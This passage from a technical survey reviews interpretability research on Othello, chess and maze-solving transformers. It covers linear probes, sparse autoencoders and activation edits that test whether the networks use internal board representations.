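The researchers also ran a narrower test of whether individual rules work as the trees suggest. For each playable square, they chose two patterns of three squares, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column, either of which makes a move there legal. They set the neurons for one pattern to zero, then compared positions where only that pattern made the move legal with positions where only the other did. On average, the move's probability fell by 0.057 in the first group and 0.031 in the second.

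The difference was clearer for the 48 squares outside the middle sixteen, where the move lost more than nine-tenths of its probability in 34% of cases in the first group and 8% in the second. The trees therefore identify neurons that the network uses for particular lines. But in about two-thirds of cases in the first group, the move kept at least a tenth of its probability, so the network must have other ways of computing that it is legal.

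### Legal moves before the full board

If the network always worked out the legal moves from the board, it should get the board right at an earlier layer than the moves. Nanda and colleagues looked for the earliest layer at which the linear probes read all 64 squares correctly. They also applied the network's output matrix to the residual stream after each layer, as if that layer were the last, and looked for the earliest layer at which the top predictions were exactly the legal moves. From about move 30, the correct moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board, and this became more common as the game went on.

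A shortcut could explain why the legal moves often come before the correct board. Late in a game, an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so the network may need to know only which squares are empty and a little about their neighbours. A single misread disc in a far corner could also make the board count as correct later without affecting any move, so the researchers repeated the comparison with looser requirements. They first required only 90% of the squares to be correct, and then only the squares that make the legal moves legal. The moves still often came before the board.

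Board edits nevertheless worked in this part of the game. In 1,000 positions after move 30, the edited network made 0.112 errors on average, compared with 1.988 for the null intervention, so the network can't be relying entirely on a shortcut that ignores who owns the discs. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it has more than one circuit for finding legal moves, or that early layers make a rough prediction that later layers refine using the board.

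Hazineh and colleagues found that their edits worked mainly early in the game, but they edited one layer at a time, while Nanda and colleagues edited every layer. This difference may explain why the two sets of results seem to conflict. Editing one layer leaves intact what earlier layers have already contributed to the prediction, and that may be a larger share of the prediction late in the game.

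### The same board from different moves

Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. In some openings, for example, swapping Black's first two moves leaves the board the same, so White has the same legal moves. A network that predicts moves from the board should make the same predictions after both sequences.

Vafa and colleagues (2024) tested networks for this kind of consistency. According to Cao and colleagues, the network trained on random games passed, but the one trained on championship games didn't. It predicted a move after one opening but not after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it then produced were invalid.

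Cao and colleagues conclude that a network can predict legal moves, and a probe can read the board from it, even though the network is probably memorising patterns in its training sequences. They therefore want evidence that a network follows the rules for how the board changes, as well as evidence that it represents the board. Chawla and colleagues define a world model less strictly, as an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state behind the data. A network could meet this definition and still fail a consistency test if its predictions also depended on how the game reached the current board.

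The two definitions give the same answer for the network trained on random games, which Nanda and colleagues used for all their edits. The championship network was also much worse at predicting legal moves. Its failure on the consistency test doesn't undermine the edits on the random-game network, but it means that a good probe score on one network is weak evidence that another network with the same design tracks the board consistently.

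### What sparse autoencoders recover

Unlike the probes described so far, sparse autoencoders don't need labels chosen by researchers, so Othello-GPT can be used to test whether they find the board on their own. In an early attempt in 2024, only 9 of the 180 board features that linear probes could read accurately had a matching feature in the autoencoder, and all 9 were for empty squares. Later adjustments raised the number of matches to 33. The autoencoder had only 1,024 features, and the Othello network, which the researchers had trained themselves, still predicted illegal moves about 5% of the time.

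Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, ran a much larger comparison. They trained more than 500 autoencoders on the original Othello-GPT and as many on a chess network, and scored them in two ways. Coverage asks whether single features match single facts about the board, such as "D5 is mine":

coverage = average over facts g of [max over features i of F1(i, g)].

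Reconstruction asks whether the features can recover the board together. For each feature, the researchers noted the facts that were true at least 95% of the time when it was active. They then rebuilt each position from the facts attached to its active features, and calculated the F1 score of the result. The best scores were:

| Method | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction |
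|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, untrained network | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probes | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

An autoencoder can score well on reconstruction and poorly on coverage if its features represent combinations of discs. Suppose one feature is active exactly when B4 and C4 are both "yours", which happens in 40% of the positions where B4 is "yours". As a test for whether B4 is "yours", the feature has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.4, so its F1 score is about 0.57. If other features cover the remaining 60%, the autoencoder can still recover B4 perfectly.

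The gap in Othello coverage between the autoencoders and the linear probes may also be smaller than reported. Cao and colleagues found that the scoring code leaves out the 64 facts about empty squares but still divides by all 192, so an autoencoder can score at most 128/192, or 0.667. If Karvonen and colleagues calculated the autoencoders' 0.52 this way, the corrected figure is about 0.78. The probes' 0.99 exceeds the limit, so it must come from a different calculation. The reconstruction scores don't have this problem, and on them the autoencoders come close to the probes in Othello but not in chess.

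*How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) is more favourable to autoencoders. It found that they captured features combining several facts more robustly and separated them better, while linear probes mainly picked up whatever helped with classification. This is compatible with the benchmark, which scores features on how well they match facts that researchers listed in advance. A feature for a useful combination of discs lowers coverage even if the network uses that combination. For editing one chosen square, however, a labelled probe has the advantage of providing a vector for that square.

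### Separating squares from states

The linear probes have a different weakness: they treat "D5 is mine" and "D6 is mine" as unrelated facts. Nothing in their design reflects that the first fact shares a state with the second and a square with "D5 is yours". The tensor product probe of Lee and colleagues builds in this structure. It scores state c on square s as

score(s, c) = r_sᵀ B f_c, with B = M(h).

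Here r_s is a vector for the square, f_c is a vector for the state, and M is a linear map that turns the activations h into a matrix B. The score is still linear in h, so each pair of square and state still corresponds to a direction in activation space. The 192 directions are now built from a shared set of square vectors and state vectors and the same map M.

In the main version, each r_s has 52 entries and each f_c has 2. Two entries are enough for three states because adding a constant to all three scores doesn't change the softmax output, so only two differences need to be represented. The researchers found that one of these separated empty squares from occupied ones and the other separated "mine" from "yours".

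The tensor product probe needs little more than half the weights of an ordinary probe. Lee and colleagues tested whether it needs fewer weights simply because the 192 vectors resemble one another, without any structure of squares and states. They compressed the ordinary probe with a standard method that keeps only the most important shared directions. With about as many weights as the tensor product probe, the compressed probe was only 85% accurate. It needed 50% more weights to reach 99%.

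Editing a square from one state to another means changing B by

ΔB = r_s(f_new − f_old)ᵀ

and then finding a change to h that produces this change in B. These edits worked about as well as edits with ordinary probe vectors. The tensor product probe therefore gives a more compact description of the directions, but no clear gain in control.

Lee and colleagues also measured how closely the square vectors follow the layout of the board. The distance between two squares in rows and columns explained 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were. Some of this could come from the games themselves, since neighbouring squares often have discs of the same colour. As a control, they took the same boards and replaced the network's activations with sums of random vectors, one for each combination of square and state. There the figure was 24%, and with randomly coloured boards it was 3%. So the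 network's activations contain information about the layout beyond what the design of the probe and the statistics of the boards would produce. They did not test whether the network uses this information to find legal moves.

### One network, two sets of rules

Chawla and colleagues created MetaOthello, a family of Othello variants, and trained networks on equal mixtures of two games to see what happens to the board directions when one network has to follow two sets of rules. In NoMidFlip, a move flips only the two outermost discs in a trapped line. DelFlank removes trapped discs and allows any move next to one of the player's own discs. Iago has the same rules as ordinary Othello, but the tokens for the squares are scrambled.

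In the network trained on ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip, the probe vectors for the two games had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 in early and late layers. The similarity for DelFlank was 0.67, and that was already enough for one game's probes to edit the other's boards. For Iago, it was 0.03, no better than chance, but a single rotation fitted to align the two sets of vectors raised it to 0.98. The same procedure also made random vectors more similar, because a rotation in 512 dimensions can be adjusted in many ways, but it raised them only to 0.68.

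They then tested a rotation on the activations themselves. They gave the network a game of ordinary Othello, rotated its activations at one layer, and scored its output against the corresponding moves in Iago:

α = 1 − D(P‖Q)/D(P‖U).

P is the ideal set of move probabilities, Q is the network's set, and U gives every move equal probability. D measures how far its second argument is from its first. A perfect prediction scores 1 and a random guess scores 0. Without the rotation, α was −2.9. With it, α was close to 1 at every layer except the last, where too little computation remained for the network to use the change. The two games therefore share a board representation up to a rotation, although a probe from one game would appear useless on the other without that rotation.

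Sharing the directions creates a difficulty when a sequence of moves is legal in both games but leads to different boards. An ideal network should weight each game by its probability. If the games are equally likely, and the first allows 8 moves and the second 10, a move legal only in the first should get a probability of 0.5/8, or 0.0625. A move legal in both should get 0.5/8 + 0.5/10, or 0.1125.

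Chawla and colleagues traced how the network separates ordinary Othello from NoMidFlip. The neurons in layer 4 write a signal mainly for the squares whose state differs between the two games. One attention head in layer 5 then passes on information about which game is being played. Before any edit, moves legal only in ordinary Othello received 0.48 of the probability that the network gave to moves legal in just one of the games. Pushing these components along the direction for ordinary Othello raised that share to 0.68, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 0.01. The same kind of edit on the next most important head in layer 5 had no effect.

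The board directions don't fully determine the network's moves. Adding a vector for the game at layer 5 made the network favour NoMidFlip's moves, but barely changed the accuracy of the NoMidFlip board probes in later layers. A researcher who edited only individual squares would miss this way of steering the network.

Random DelFlank games soon include a move that ordinary Othello forbids. The researchers expected about 19,500 of 20 million games to remain legal under both sets of rules at move 5, and 19 at move 10. On longer sequences that are legal in both games, the network's layer 5 mostly represents the ordinary board, which probes read with about 99% accuracy, compared with 67% for DelFlank's. Adding a vector for DelFlank at layer 5 did almost nothing, but adding it at layer 2 shifted the predictions towards DelFlank's moves and raised the accuracy of the DelFlank board probe to 77%.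 An edit can therefore fail at one layer because the network has already selected between the games at an earlier one. Chawla and colleagues trained each network only once, so their results don't show how much these layers would vary between training runs.

### Probes for illegal moves

Cao and colleagues asked whether the original network's activations reveal illegal moves as well as the board position. They distinguished three kinds of illegal move: playing on an occupied square, playing on an empty square without trapping any discs, and making a move that would be legal only for the other player. For each position, they fed the network either the legal move from the game or an illegal substitute, and trained linear probes on the activations after layer 5.

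A probe that classified moves as legal or illegal was 89% accurate. Another, which also identified the type of violation, was 78% accurate, compared with 25% for guessing. It did worst on moves to occupied squares, with an F1 score of 0.64, even though a program could detect nearly all of these violations by checking whether the same token appears earlier in the move list. One possible reason is that squares never repeat in the training games, so the network had no need to represent repetition.

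The researchers also tried to detect illegal moves without labels. They measured how far the activations z moved from one turn to the next,

d_t = ‖z_t − z_{t−1}‖,

and compared this with the usual distance at the same point in legal games. Illegal moves tended to produce shorter steps. After averaging over neighbouring turns, the resulting score was higher for a random illegal move than for a random legal one 68% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Measuring the distance between the features of a sparse autoencoder instead raised this to about 75%. Neither version would make a reliable alarm. At the threshold that the researchers chose for the first, 37% of legal moves in one test set also triggered it.

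When Cao and colleagues had the network generate 1,000 games by sampling from its own predictions, 885 contained no illegal moves. They also compared pairs of legal moves from the same position, where one move flipped a particular disc and the other did not. The board probe's output for that disc differed sharply between the two moves, as the capture rule requires.

These results don't show that the network uses the directions for illegal moves. The probes read activations after the network has received the illegal move, but its task is to predict moves before receiving them. Cao and colleagues leave the causal test to future work. That test would push the activations towards each kind of violation and check whether the network then predicts moves that break the corresponding rule.

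## Chess models trained on game records

The Othello edits worked on a network trained on random games. The network trained on championship games had only 132,921 games and was much worse at predicting legal moves, so it remained unclear whether training on human games can produce a board representation that researchers can edit. Chess is a good test because billions of recorded games are available. Human players also differ in strength, which a network could infer from the moves along with the board.

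### Karvonen's models

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two transformers on 16 million human games from Lichess, an online chess site. One has 8 layers and 25 million parameters, and the other has 16 layers and 50 million parameters. Both have a residual stream of 512 activations. They receive the written record of a game, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", one character at a time and learn to predict the next character. The notation doesn't always give a piece's starting square. For example, "Nf3" means only that a knight moved to f3, so working out which square is now empty requires knowing the position.

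The larger model made legal moves 99.8% of the time and the smaller one 99.6%. Karvonen tested them against the weakest level of the chess program Stockfish, which has an Elo rating of roughly 1300 (higher is stronger). Counting a draw as half a win, the larger model won 64% of the time and the smaller one 46%. In a sample of 100 games, every game had departed from all the training games by the tenth turn, so the models were not replaying memorised games.

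### Reading the board and the players' ratings

Karvonen's board probes sort each square into one of 13 classes: empty, or one of six kinds of piece belonging to either player. He trained one set of probes on White's turns and another on Black's. Within each set, "mine" always means the same colour, so the probes can work whether the network codes pieces as white and black or as mine and yours. They therefore avoid the problem with the first linear probes on Othello-GPT, which performed poorly because they were trained to read colour across both players' turns. But they can't show which coding the network uses.

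A second kind of probe predicted the strength of the player with the white pieces from activations between turns 25 and 35. Karvonen first had it predict the exact rating. It was off by 150 points on average, but a probe on an untrained network was off by only 215, because most of the players had ratings between 1550 and 1900. He then asked an easier question, whether the player's rating was below 1550 or above 2050, and left out everyone in between. The best accuracies, in per cent, were:

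| Network | Squares | Rating group |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, trained | 99.6 | 90.5 |
| 8 layers, trained | 99.1 | 88.6 |
| 16 layers, untrained | 74.7 | 69.3 |
| 8 layers, untrained | 75.0 | 70.2 |

Probes on the 16-layer model close 98% of the gap between the untrained network's accuracy and 100% for squares, and 69% for ratings. The ratings figure is probably too low, because strong players sometimes play badly and no method could classify every game correctly.

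The board probes were most accurate at layer 6 of the smaller model and layer 12 of the larger one, and the rating probes at the last layer. Karvonen suggests that the network computes the board and a range of possible moves while separately estimating the player's strength, and that this estimate then influences which move it predicts.

### From squares to whole boards

An accuracy of 99% per square sounds close to perfect, but a board has 64 squares, and a single error makes the position wrong. At 99.2% per square, which lies between the scores of Karvonen's two models, the share of boards with no errors would be

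0.992⁶⁴ ≈ 0.60

if errors on different squares were independent. The models' own scores of 99.1% and 99.6% give 56% and 77%.

Errors are unlikely to be independent, because a probe that misplaces a piece usually gets two squares wrong, the one where it puts the piece and the one where the piece is. At 99.2% accuracy per square, the average board has about 0.51 errors (64 × 0.008). If errors always came in pairs, about 77% of boards would be correct, instead of the 60% expected if errors were independent. Without assuming how errors cluster, we can say only that at least 49% of boards are correct, since every incorrect board has at least one error.

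Walker and Lyons (2026), in *Chess-World-Model*, trained networks to output the full position after every move, and measured accuracy on both single labels and whole positions. Each position has 75 labels, 64 for the squares and 11 for other facts, such as whether a player may still castle. One small transformer got 99.22% of the labels right but only 67.15% of the positions. Independent errors would have given about 56% (0.9922⁷⁵), so the errors tended to fall in the same positions. Because these networks were trained directly on the position, their results give only a rough idea of how Karvonen's probes would score on whole boards.

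Empty squares can also inflate the average accuracy. At least half the board is always empty, and the proportion grows as players capture pieces. For *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 12-layer chess transformers on several datasets, including Karvonen's Lichess games. A probe on the Lichess model's last layer was 97.0% accurate over all squares, but 91.8% accurate over squares that held a piece or that the probe labelled as occupied. Karvonen's probes seem less affected, because their F1 scores were at least 0.97 for every kind of piece, compared with 0.47 to 0.68 for probes on the untrained networks.

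### Removing a piece

To test whether the network uses the board that the probes read, Karvonen removed pieces from its activations. He first found the network's most likely move, such as a white pawn from c2 to c3. He then subtracted the c2 probe's "my pawn" vector from the residual stream, leaving the game record unchanged. Finally, he sampled five moves from the edited network and checked whether they were legal on a board without that pawn. Removing the piece that the network would most likely move makes the test harder, because most moves would still be legal if a random piece were removed.

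Over 5,000 positions, these percentages of the sampled moves were legal:

| Model | Legal on the original board | Legal with the piece removed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, unedited | 99.9 | 40.5 |
| 16 layers, edited | 85.4 | 92.0 |
| 8 layers, unedited | 99.8 | 41.0 |
| 8 layers, edited | 81.8 | 90.4 |

For the 16-layer model, the edit raised the legal-move rate on the changed board from 40.5% to 92.0%. This is 87% of the possible improvement, since a perfect edit would presumably have raised the rate to about 99.9%.

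The network could have achieved much of this by not moving the deleted piece, but the edit also affected its moves with other pieces. Removing a piece makes new moves legal, because other pieces can now move onto or through its square. The edited 16-layer model's legal-move rate was 6.6 percentage points higher on the changed board than on the original, so at least 6.6% of its moves were legal only because the piece was gone. The unedited model made such moves at most 0.1% of the time.

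In one example, deleting the pawn on c2 had the side effect of making the probes read the other white pawns less clearly. Karvonen's post *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* reports that subtracting the piece's vector worked better alone than when he also added the vector for an empty square. In Othello, by contrast, adding the "empty" vector was enough to erase a disc almost perfectly.

Part of the remaining error comes from using one strength for every position. When Karvonen tried many strengths on each position and kept one that worked, the legal-move rate reached about 98%. He also tried calculating the strength in advance so that the probe's score for the piece would always fall to −10. With h for the activations, w for the piece's probe vector and v for the vector to subtract, the strength is

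s = (w·h + 10)/(w·v).

This was 1 to 2 percentage points worse than using a single fixed strength. Evidently, precise control of the probe's score doesn't give equally precise control of the network's moves.

### Two ways to make a skill vector

Karvonen also tried to change how well the models play, using two skill vectors. He made the first from the rating probe by subtracting its weights for "low skill" from its weights for "high skill". To make the second, a difference vector, he averaged the activations separately over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak players, again between turns 25 and 35, and subtracted the weak players' average from the strong players'. The two sets of games were not otherwise matched, so this vector may also reflect other differences between the sets, such as the openings that strong players prefer.

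He then added or subtracted a multiple of the vector at several layers, for every character of the game record, and had the models play Stockfish. Half of the tests began from the normal starting position and half from a board on which 20 random moves had already been played. Each win rate comes from 5,000 games, with the difference vector used for the edits:

| Model and starting board | Unedited | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
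|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 8 layers, normal | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 16 layers, random | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 8 layers, random | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

Without edits, win rates on normal boards are slightly higher than in the first test, where Karvonen limited Stockfish's thinking time instead of the number of positions it could examine.

On normal boards, subtracting the vector made the 16-layer model lose most of its games, while adding it raised the win rate by only 2.7 percentage points. That gain is about three times its standard error, but Karvonen reported the best of several settings, which tends to exaggerate small gains. He suggests there was little room for improvement because the average rating in the training games, 1,690, was already above the model's level.

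The large drop in performance is weaker evidence than it looks because almost any disruption could make a network play worse, even if its moves remained over 98% legal, as Karvonen required. A random vector of the same length would be a useful control. The gains on random boards are more convincing because disruption is unlikely to make a model win 2.6 times as often.

Probe weights also raised the win rate on random boards, to 42.2% for the 16-layer model, almost as high as with the difference vector, and to 24.7% for the 8-layer model. Karvonen writes that the difference vector was more successful in every skill test, but when he subtracted the vectors on normal boards, probe weights reduced the win rates more, to 7.9% and 3.8%. Maia-2, a later chess network, receives the players' ratings as part of its input, so its skill level can be set without such a vector.

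### Why random openings make the models play badly

Without an edit, 20 random moves cut the 16-layer model's win rate from 69.6% to 16.7%. Random moves may often leave one side with a large advantage, which would make the better player win less reliably. That could explain only part of the drop, because it would push win rates towards 50%, and both models fell far below that.

Karvonen's explanation for the models' weak play after random openings is that they learned to predict the players' next moves rather than to win. Players who begin with 20 random moves are probably weak, so a good prediction is another weak move. The rating probe supports this explanation, as it classified 99.4% of 4,000 games with random openings as low-skill. If the explanation is right, adding the skill vector makes the network predict the moves of stronger players, and the network already has much of the ability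 to do so.

The probe's "low skill" label for games that begin with random moves is not conclusive. Karvonen trained the probe to sort human games into two classes, and these games resemble neither. The probe may output "low skill" for any unfamiliar activations. The improvement in play is better evidence, since it doesn't depend on whether the probe classifies these games correctly.

The models may also lose track of the board or judge it badly, because they have rarely seen such positions. Related networks make more mistakes in unfamiliar positions. The largest networks that Walker and Lyons trained got at most 0.05% of positions wrong in human games, but between 1% and 3.4% in random games of the same length. Balogh and Jelasity had their Lichess model play against an opponent that moved at random, and counted the games in which the model made an illegal move or wrongly predicted the end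 of the game. This happened in 11% of games after openings from the training data, 24% after 20 random moves and 50% after 60.

Both explanations are probably partly right. Adding the vector recovered 26.5 of the 52.9 percentage points that the 16-layer model had lost, or about half. Missing ability can't explain the recovered half, since a fixed vector supplies no information about the position. The rest might come from poor tracking, or from a crude edit that leaves some of the imitation in place. Comparing the accuracy of the board probes on normal and random openings would help distinguish these possibilities.

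### Edits through probes and sparse autoencoders

Davis and colleagues studied board edits on a larger scale, using a 12-layer transformer trained on 94 million Lichess games. Their notation gives each move's starting and ending squares, as in "e2e4", with one token per square. The network made legal moves 99.9% of the time, and most of its illegal moves came just after a pawn promotion, which is rare.

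The length of a probe's weight vector depends on how the probe was trained, so the researchers rescaled each vector u before adding it:

h' = h + η · (‖LayerNorm(h)‖/‖u‖) · u.

LayerNorm brings activations to a standard scale before the next part of the network uses them. Dividing the probe vector by its length, ‖u‖, lets η set the length of the edit relative to the normalised activations. The main tests used η = 0.5.

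They also replaced Karvonen's samples of five moves with a measure that uses all of the network's probabilities. If y_v is the probability of token v, the legal-move probability mass on a board B is

P(B) = sum of y_v over all tokens v that fit a legal move on B.

The unedited network scored 99.7% on the original boards and 41.0% on the boards with the piece removed. Subtracting the piece's probe vector raised the score on the modified boards to 88.8%, about four-fifths of the possible improvement.

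The probe vectors can also move several pieces at once. After White plays e2e4 and Black replies d7d5, the network gave 75.8% to moving the pawn on e4, which can capture the pawn on d5. Davis and colleagues added black pawns on d7 and e5 and removed those on d5 and e7, all with a single vector:

u = w(d7) + w(e5) − w(d5) − w(e7),

where w(d7) is the probe's "black pawn" vector for d7, and so on. On the edited board, a pawn on e5 blocks White's pawn and there is nothing for it to capture. The network then gave it almost no probability and gave 76% to the pawn on d2.

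The researchers tried two ways of making the same edits with sparse autoencoders. In one, they trained a probe on the autoencoder's features and used the decoder to turn the probe's weights into a vector in the residual stream. In the other, they compared the average features of positions with and without a given piece on a given square. Both scored about 41%. With 403,848 edits, the difference from the unedited network was statistically significant but too small to be useful.

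These autoencoders also lost information about the board. Probes on their features reached at most 88% accuracy per square, compared with 95% for probes on the original activations. Davis and colleagues blame the lack of labels more than the loss of information. But on average only about 14 features were active at a time, while a chess position can have 32 pieces, so the features could not have represented each piece separately. Other autoencoders recovered chess positions fairly well in the board-game benchmark, so editing might still work with less sparse ones.

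In a third comparison, the researchers added the network's activations from six tokens later in the game to its current ones. Moves legal on the original board received 55% of the probability mass, and moves legal on the later board received 62%. The researchers call this a patch, but activation patching replaces the current activations. Adding to them may have mixed the two positions, so this isn't a fair test of patching.

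### Pieces, colours and the order of moves

The preprint version of the same study tests whether the board directions have simpler parts. Davis and colleagues trained one probe to identify only the colour on each square and another to identify only the kind of piece. They then compared sums of these vectors with the vectors of the full probe, and found that

w(white knight) ≈ w(white) + w(knight),

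and likewise for the other pieces. For each vector of the full probe, the most similar sum was the one with the matching colour and piece.

This resembles the way Lee and colleagues built Othello directions from separate vectors for squares and states. It suggests that subtracting "white" and adding "black" might recolour a piece without a vector for that piece. However, the comparison is between probe weights, and probes have to separate white from black and knights from bishops whatever the network does, so some additivity would be unsurprising. An editing test would be stronger evidence that the network itself treats colour and piece separately.

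Davis and colleagues also tested whether the network represents a position the same way when different moves lead to it. They selected positions that at least ten different sequences reached in a set of 200,000 move sequences. They measured the cosine similarity between activations for sequences that reached the same position, then subtracted the average similarity for sequences in general. The difference was 0.04 before the first layer, 0.24 after it, 0.49 after the sixth and 0.70 after the last. Differences this large would almost never occur by chance.

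The evidence supports the claim that activations for the same position are more alike than activations in general. This is weaker than the researchers' conclusion that the representation depends on the position and not on the path to it. Sequences that lead to the same position often contain many of the same moves in a different order, and usually have the same length, so their activations should be similar even in a network that doesn't compute the board. A better comparison would use sequences of equal length that share just as many moves but end in different positions.

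A completely path-independent model, which kept only the current arrangement of pieces, would also predict human moves poorly. The arrangement doesn't show whether the king has already moved, which would make castling illegal. The earlier moves also contain evidence of the players' strength, which Karvonen's models represent. A network can therefore use a consistent board representation to predict legal moves and still keep other information about how the game reached that board.

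### How strong an edit should be, and where

Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, found that the best strength depends on how far the game has progressed. They removed the piece that the network was most likely to move, in 500 games and over the first 25 moves, and tried values of η from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.05. For move x, the best value was close to

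H(x) = 0.3 + 0.7e⁻ˣ.

This gives 0.56 for x = 1, 0.39 for x = 2 and 0.33 for x = 3, so most of the change happens in the opening, and a constant strength of about 0.3 is suitable after that. With a well-chosen strength, the model put about 92% of its probability mass on legal moves. The range of strengths that worked narrowed as the game went on, so a strong edit that was harmless at the first move could spoil the output later.

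Davis and Sukthankar suggest that each new token contributes less to the residual stream than the last, and that strong edits later in the game overwrite finer information. The size of the activations may matter too. If the chess network's residual stream is largest at the first move, as Othello-GPT's is, an edit scaled to the normalised activations would be too weak at that move unless η were larger.

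The choice of layer matters more. Karvonen edited one layer at a time in his 8-layer model and obtained these legal-move rates, in per cent, on boards with the piece removed:

| Edited layer | Legal moves | Change from the unedited model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7 | −33.3 |
| 2 | 23.0 | −18.0 |
| 3 | 47.6 | +6.6 |
| 4 | 73.4 | +32.4 |
| 5 | 85.5 | +44.5 |
| 6 | 77.2 | +36.2 |
| 7 | 56.8 | +15.8 |
| 8 | 42.5 | +1.5 |

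The unedited model scored 41.0%, so edits to the first two layers lowered the score, and an edit to the last layer barely changed it. Davis and colleagues found a similar pattern in their 12-layer network. Edits worked best at layers 3 to 7, although the probes were most accurate at layers 7 and 8. Early edits come before the network has computed much of the position, and late edits probably come too late to have much effect, as in Othello-GPT.

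This pattern helps explain an apparent conflict with Balogh and Jelasity, who conclude that the board read by their probes has no causal role in most of their models' predictions. They compared the directions in which a small change to the last layer's activations would affect the probe's error and the network's prediction error. In the Lichess model, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.03, about the same as two random vectors. They also built an opponent that chose moves to make the probe misread the board. It led the model to make an illegal move in about 6% of games, less often than an opponent that moved at random. About four-fifths of those illegal moves were also illegal on the board that the probe read, so a misread board could not explain them.

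All of these tests used probes on the last layer, where Karvonen's edits also failed. They are good evidence that the models don't use the board there, but they don't contradict the results of editing the middle layers. They also show that a model can make an illegal move even when a probe reads the relevant part of the board correctly.

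## Transformers that solve written mazes

In the maze experiments, the input lists every opening in the maze, so the network only has to collect the openings and find a route through them, whereas Othello-GPT and the chess models have to work out the board from a list of moves. Linear probes could read the maze's layout from the best of these networks, but researchers had trouble editing it along the probes' directions. They later had more success with sparse autoencoders, mainly at adding openings.

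### A maze as a list of connections

The maze is a square grid of cells, and each cell has its own token. The input lists the pairs of neighbouring cells with an opening between them, in random order, followed by the start and the target. For a 2 × 2 maze, the list might be:

(0,0)–(0,1); (0,1)–(1,1); (1,0)–(1,1);

If the start is (0,0) and the target is (1,0), the network must write the path (0,0), (0,1), (1,1), (1,0), because a wall separates the start from the target. Each connection takes four tokens: a cell, a connector, the other cell and a semicolon. Most of the mazes have no loops, so there is only one route. A 6 × 6 maze without loops has 35 connections, or 140 tokens.

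Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, studied two networks, "hallway" and "jirpy". Hallway has 6 layers and about 1.2 million parameters, and was trained only on mazes without forks. Jirpy has 12 layers and about 9.6 million parameters, and was trained on mazes with many forks. On new 6 × 6 mazes, jirpy's path ended at the target 99.2% of the time, but the whole path was correct only 82.4% of the time. When jirpy failed, its path often went through walls.

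### Reading the walls from one token

Ivanitskiy and colleagues trained a linear probe for each of the four sides of every cell. The probe predicts a wall if

h·w > 0.5,

where h is the residual stream at one token, the marker that opens the path. This is the last token before the network starts writing its answer. The probes were most accurate after layer 2. In the networks that solved mazes well and had a readable layout, accuracy was over 90%. In networks that performed poorly, it never exceeded 80%.

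The outer walls inflate these figures, because a probe can classify them correctly by always predicting a wall there. A 6 × 6 maze has 144 cell sides, of which 24 are outer walls. If the maze has no loops, it has 35 connections between cells, which account for 70 open sides. A rule that predicts a wall on every outer side and an opening everywhere else is therefore right on 94 of the 144 sides, or 65%. A probe with 90% accuracy would close about 71% of the gap between this rule and perfect accuracy, and would still get about 14 sides wrong in an average maze.

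A better baseline would count how often each cell appears in the list, which gives its number of openings. The network could get these counts just by averaging over the tokens, without representing which cells are connected.

Hallway received the same kind of list as jirpy, but the probes found no clear map of the maze inside the network. Hallway never had to choose at a fork in training, so a map would have been less useful. In jirpy, the probes improved most during the same periods of training when the network got better at solving mazes. Ivanitskiy and colleagues call this suggestive but incomplete evidence that jirpy uses the map. Some of their other networks solved mazes well without a map that linear probes could read.

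The 2023 paper reported no edits, but a poster on the same work, *Structured Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, listed them as a next step. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) later wrote, without giving success rates, that researchers in the earlier work had struggled to edit the features found by linear probes. Several researchers worked on both studies.

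### How the network gathers each connection

Spies and colleagues trained new networks and looked for a representation of the maze at the semicolons in the list. They chose two networks, each with six layers and a residual stream of 512 activations, which differ mainly in how they represent the order of the tokens. "Stan" uses learned positional encodings. Training produces a vector for each position, and the network adds it to the vector of whatever token is there. "Terry" uses rotary encodings, which affect only how strongly tokens attend to one another and add nothing directly to the residual stream.

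Three of Stan's eight first-layer attention heads, and all four of Terry's, copy each connection to the semicolon after it. At a semicolon, these heads attend to the tokens one and three places back, which are the two connected cells.

Stan's heads also divide the cells like the squares of a chessboard. One head attends mainly to the "white" cells, and the other two mainly to the "black" ones. Neighbouring cells always have opposite colours, so every connection joins a white cell to a black one. Stan's pattern also depends on position, and beyond about the 100th token the heads attend five and seven places back, to the cells of the previous connection.

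To find the directions that represent connections, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on each network's residual stream after the first layer. They first looked for features that differed between mazes with and without a given connection. This worked for some connections but not others, partly because adding a connection can change the correct path, which also changes the features that represent the path.

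They then trained a decision tree for each connection to predict, from the autoencoder's features, whether a semicolon followed that connection. Each tree's training set had 10,000 examples, half of them positive. In Terry, a single feature was almost always enough. In Stan, the trees used two features, one specific to the connection and one shared by all connections. A second autoencoder trained on Stan gave the same result.

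The researchers checked the features against the attention heads. From the heads' weights, they calculated the vector that the heads should write for each connection:

v = Σ a·W·t,

summed over the heads and the two cells. Here t is a cell's token vector, W is the matrix a head applies when copying, and a is how strongly the head attends to that cell. For Stan, these vectors closely matched the autoencoder's directions, but only after the researchers subtracted 0.6 times the shared feature from each connection's own feature. They chose 0.6 to give the best match.

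In a second check, they replaced a head's output at the semicolon with its average over mazes without the connection. This weakened the features that the decision trees had picked. In Stan, at least, the two methods agree on where the network stores a connection and which heads put it there. Replacing the heads' outputs in Terry also affected the features, but it was harder to tell which head did what.

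### Switching connections on and off

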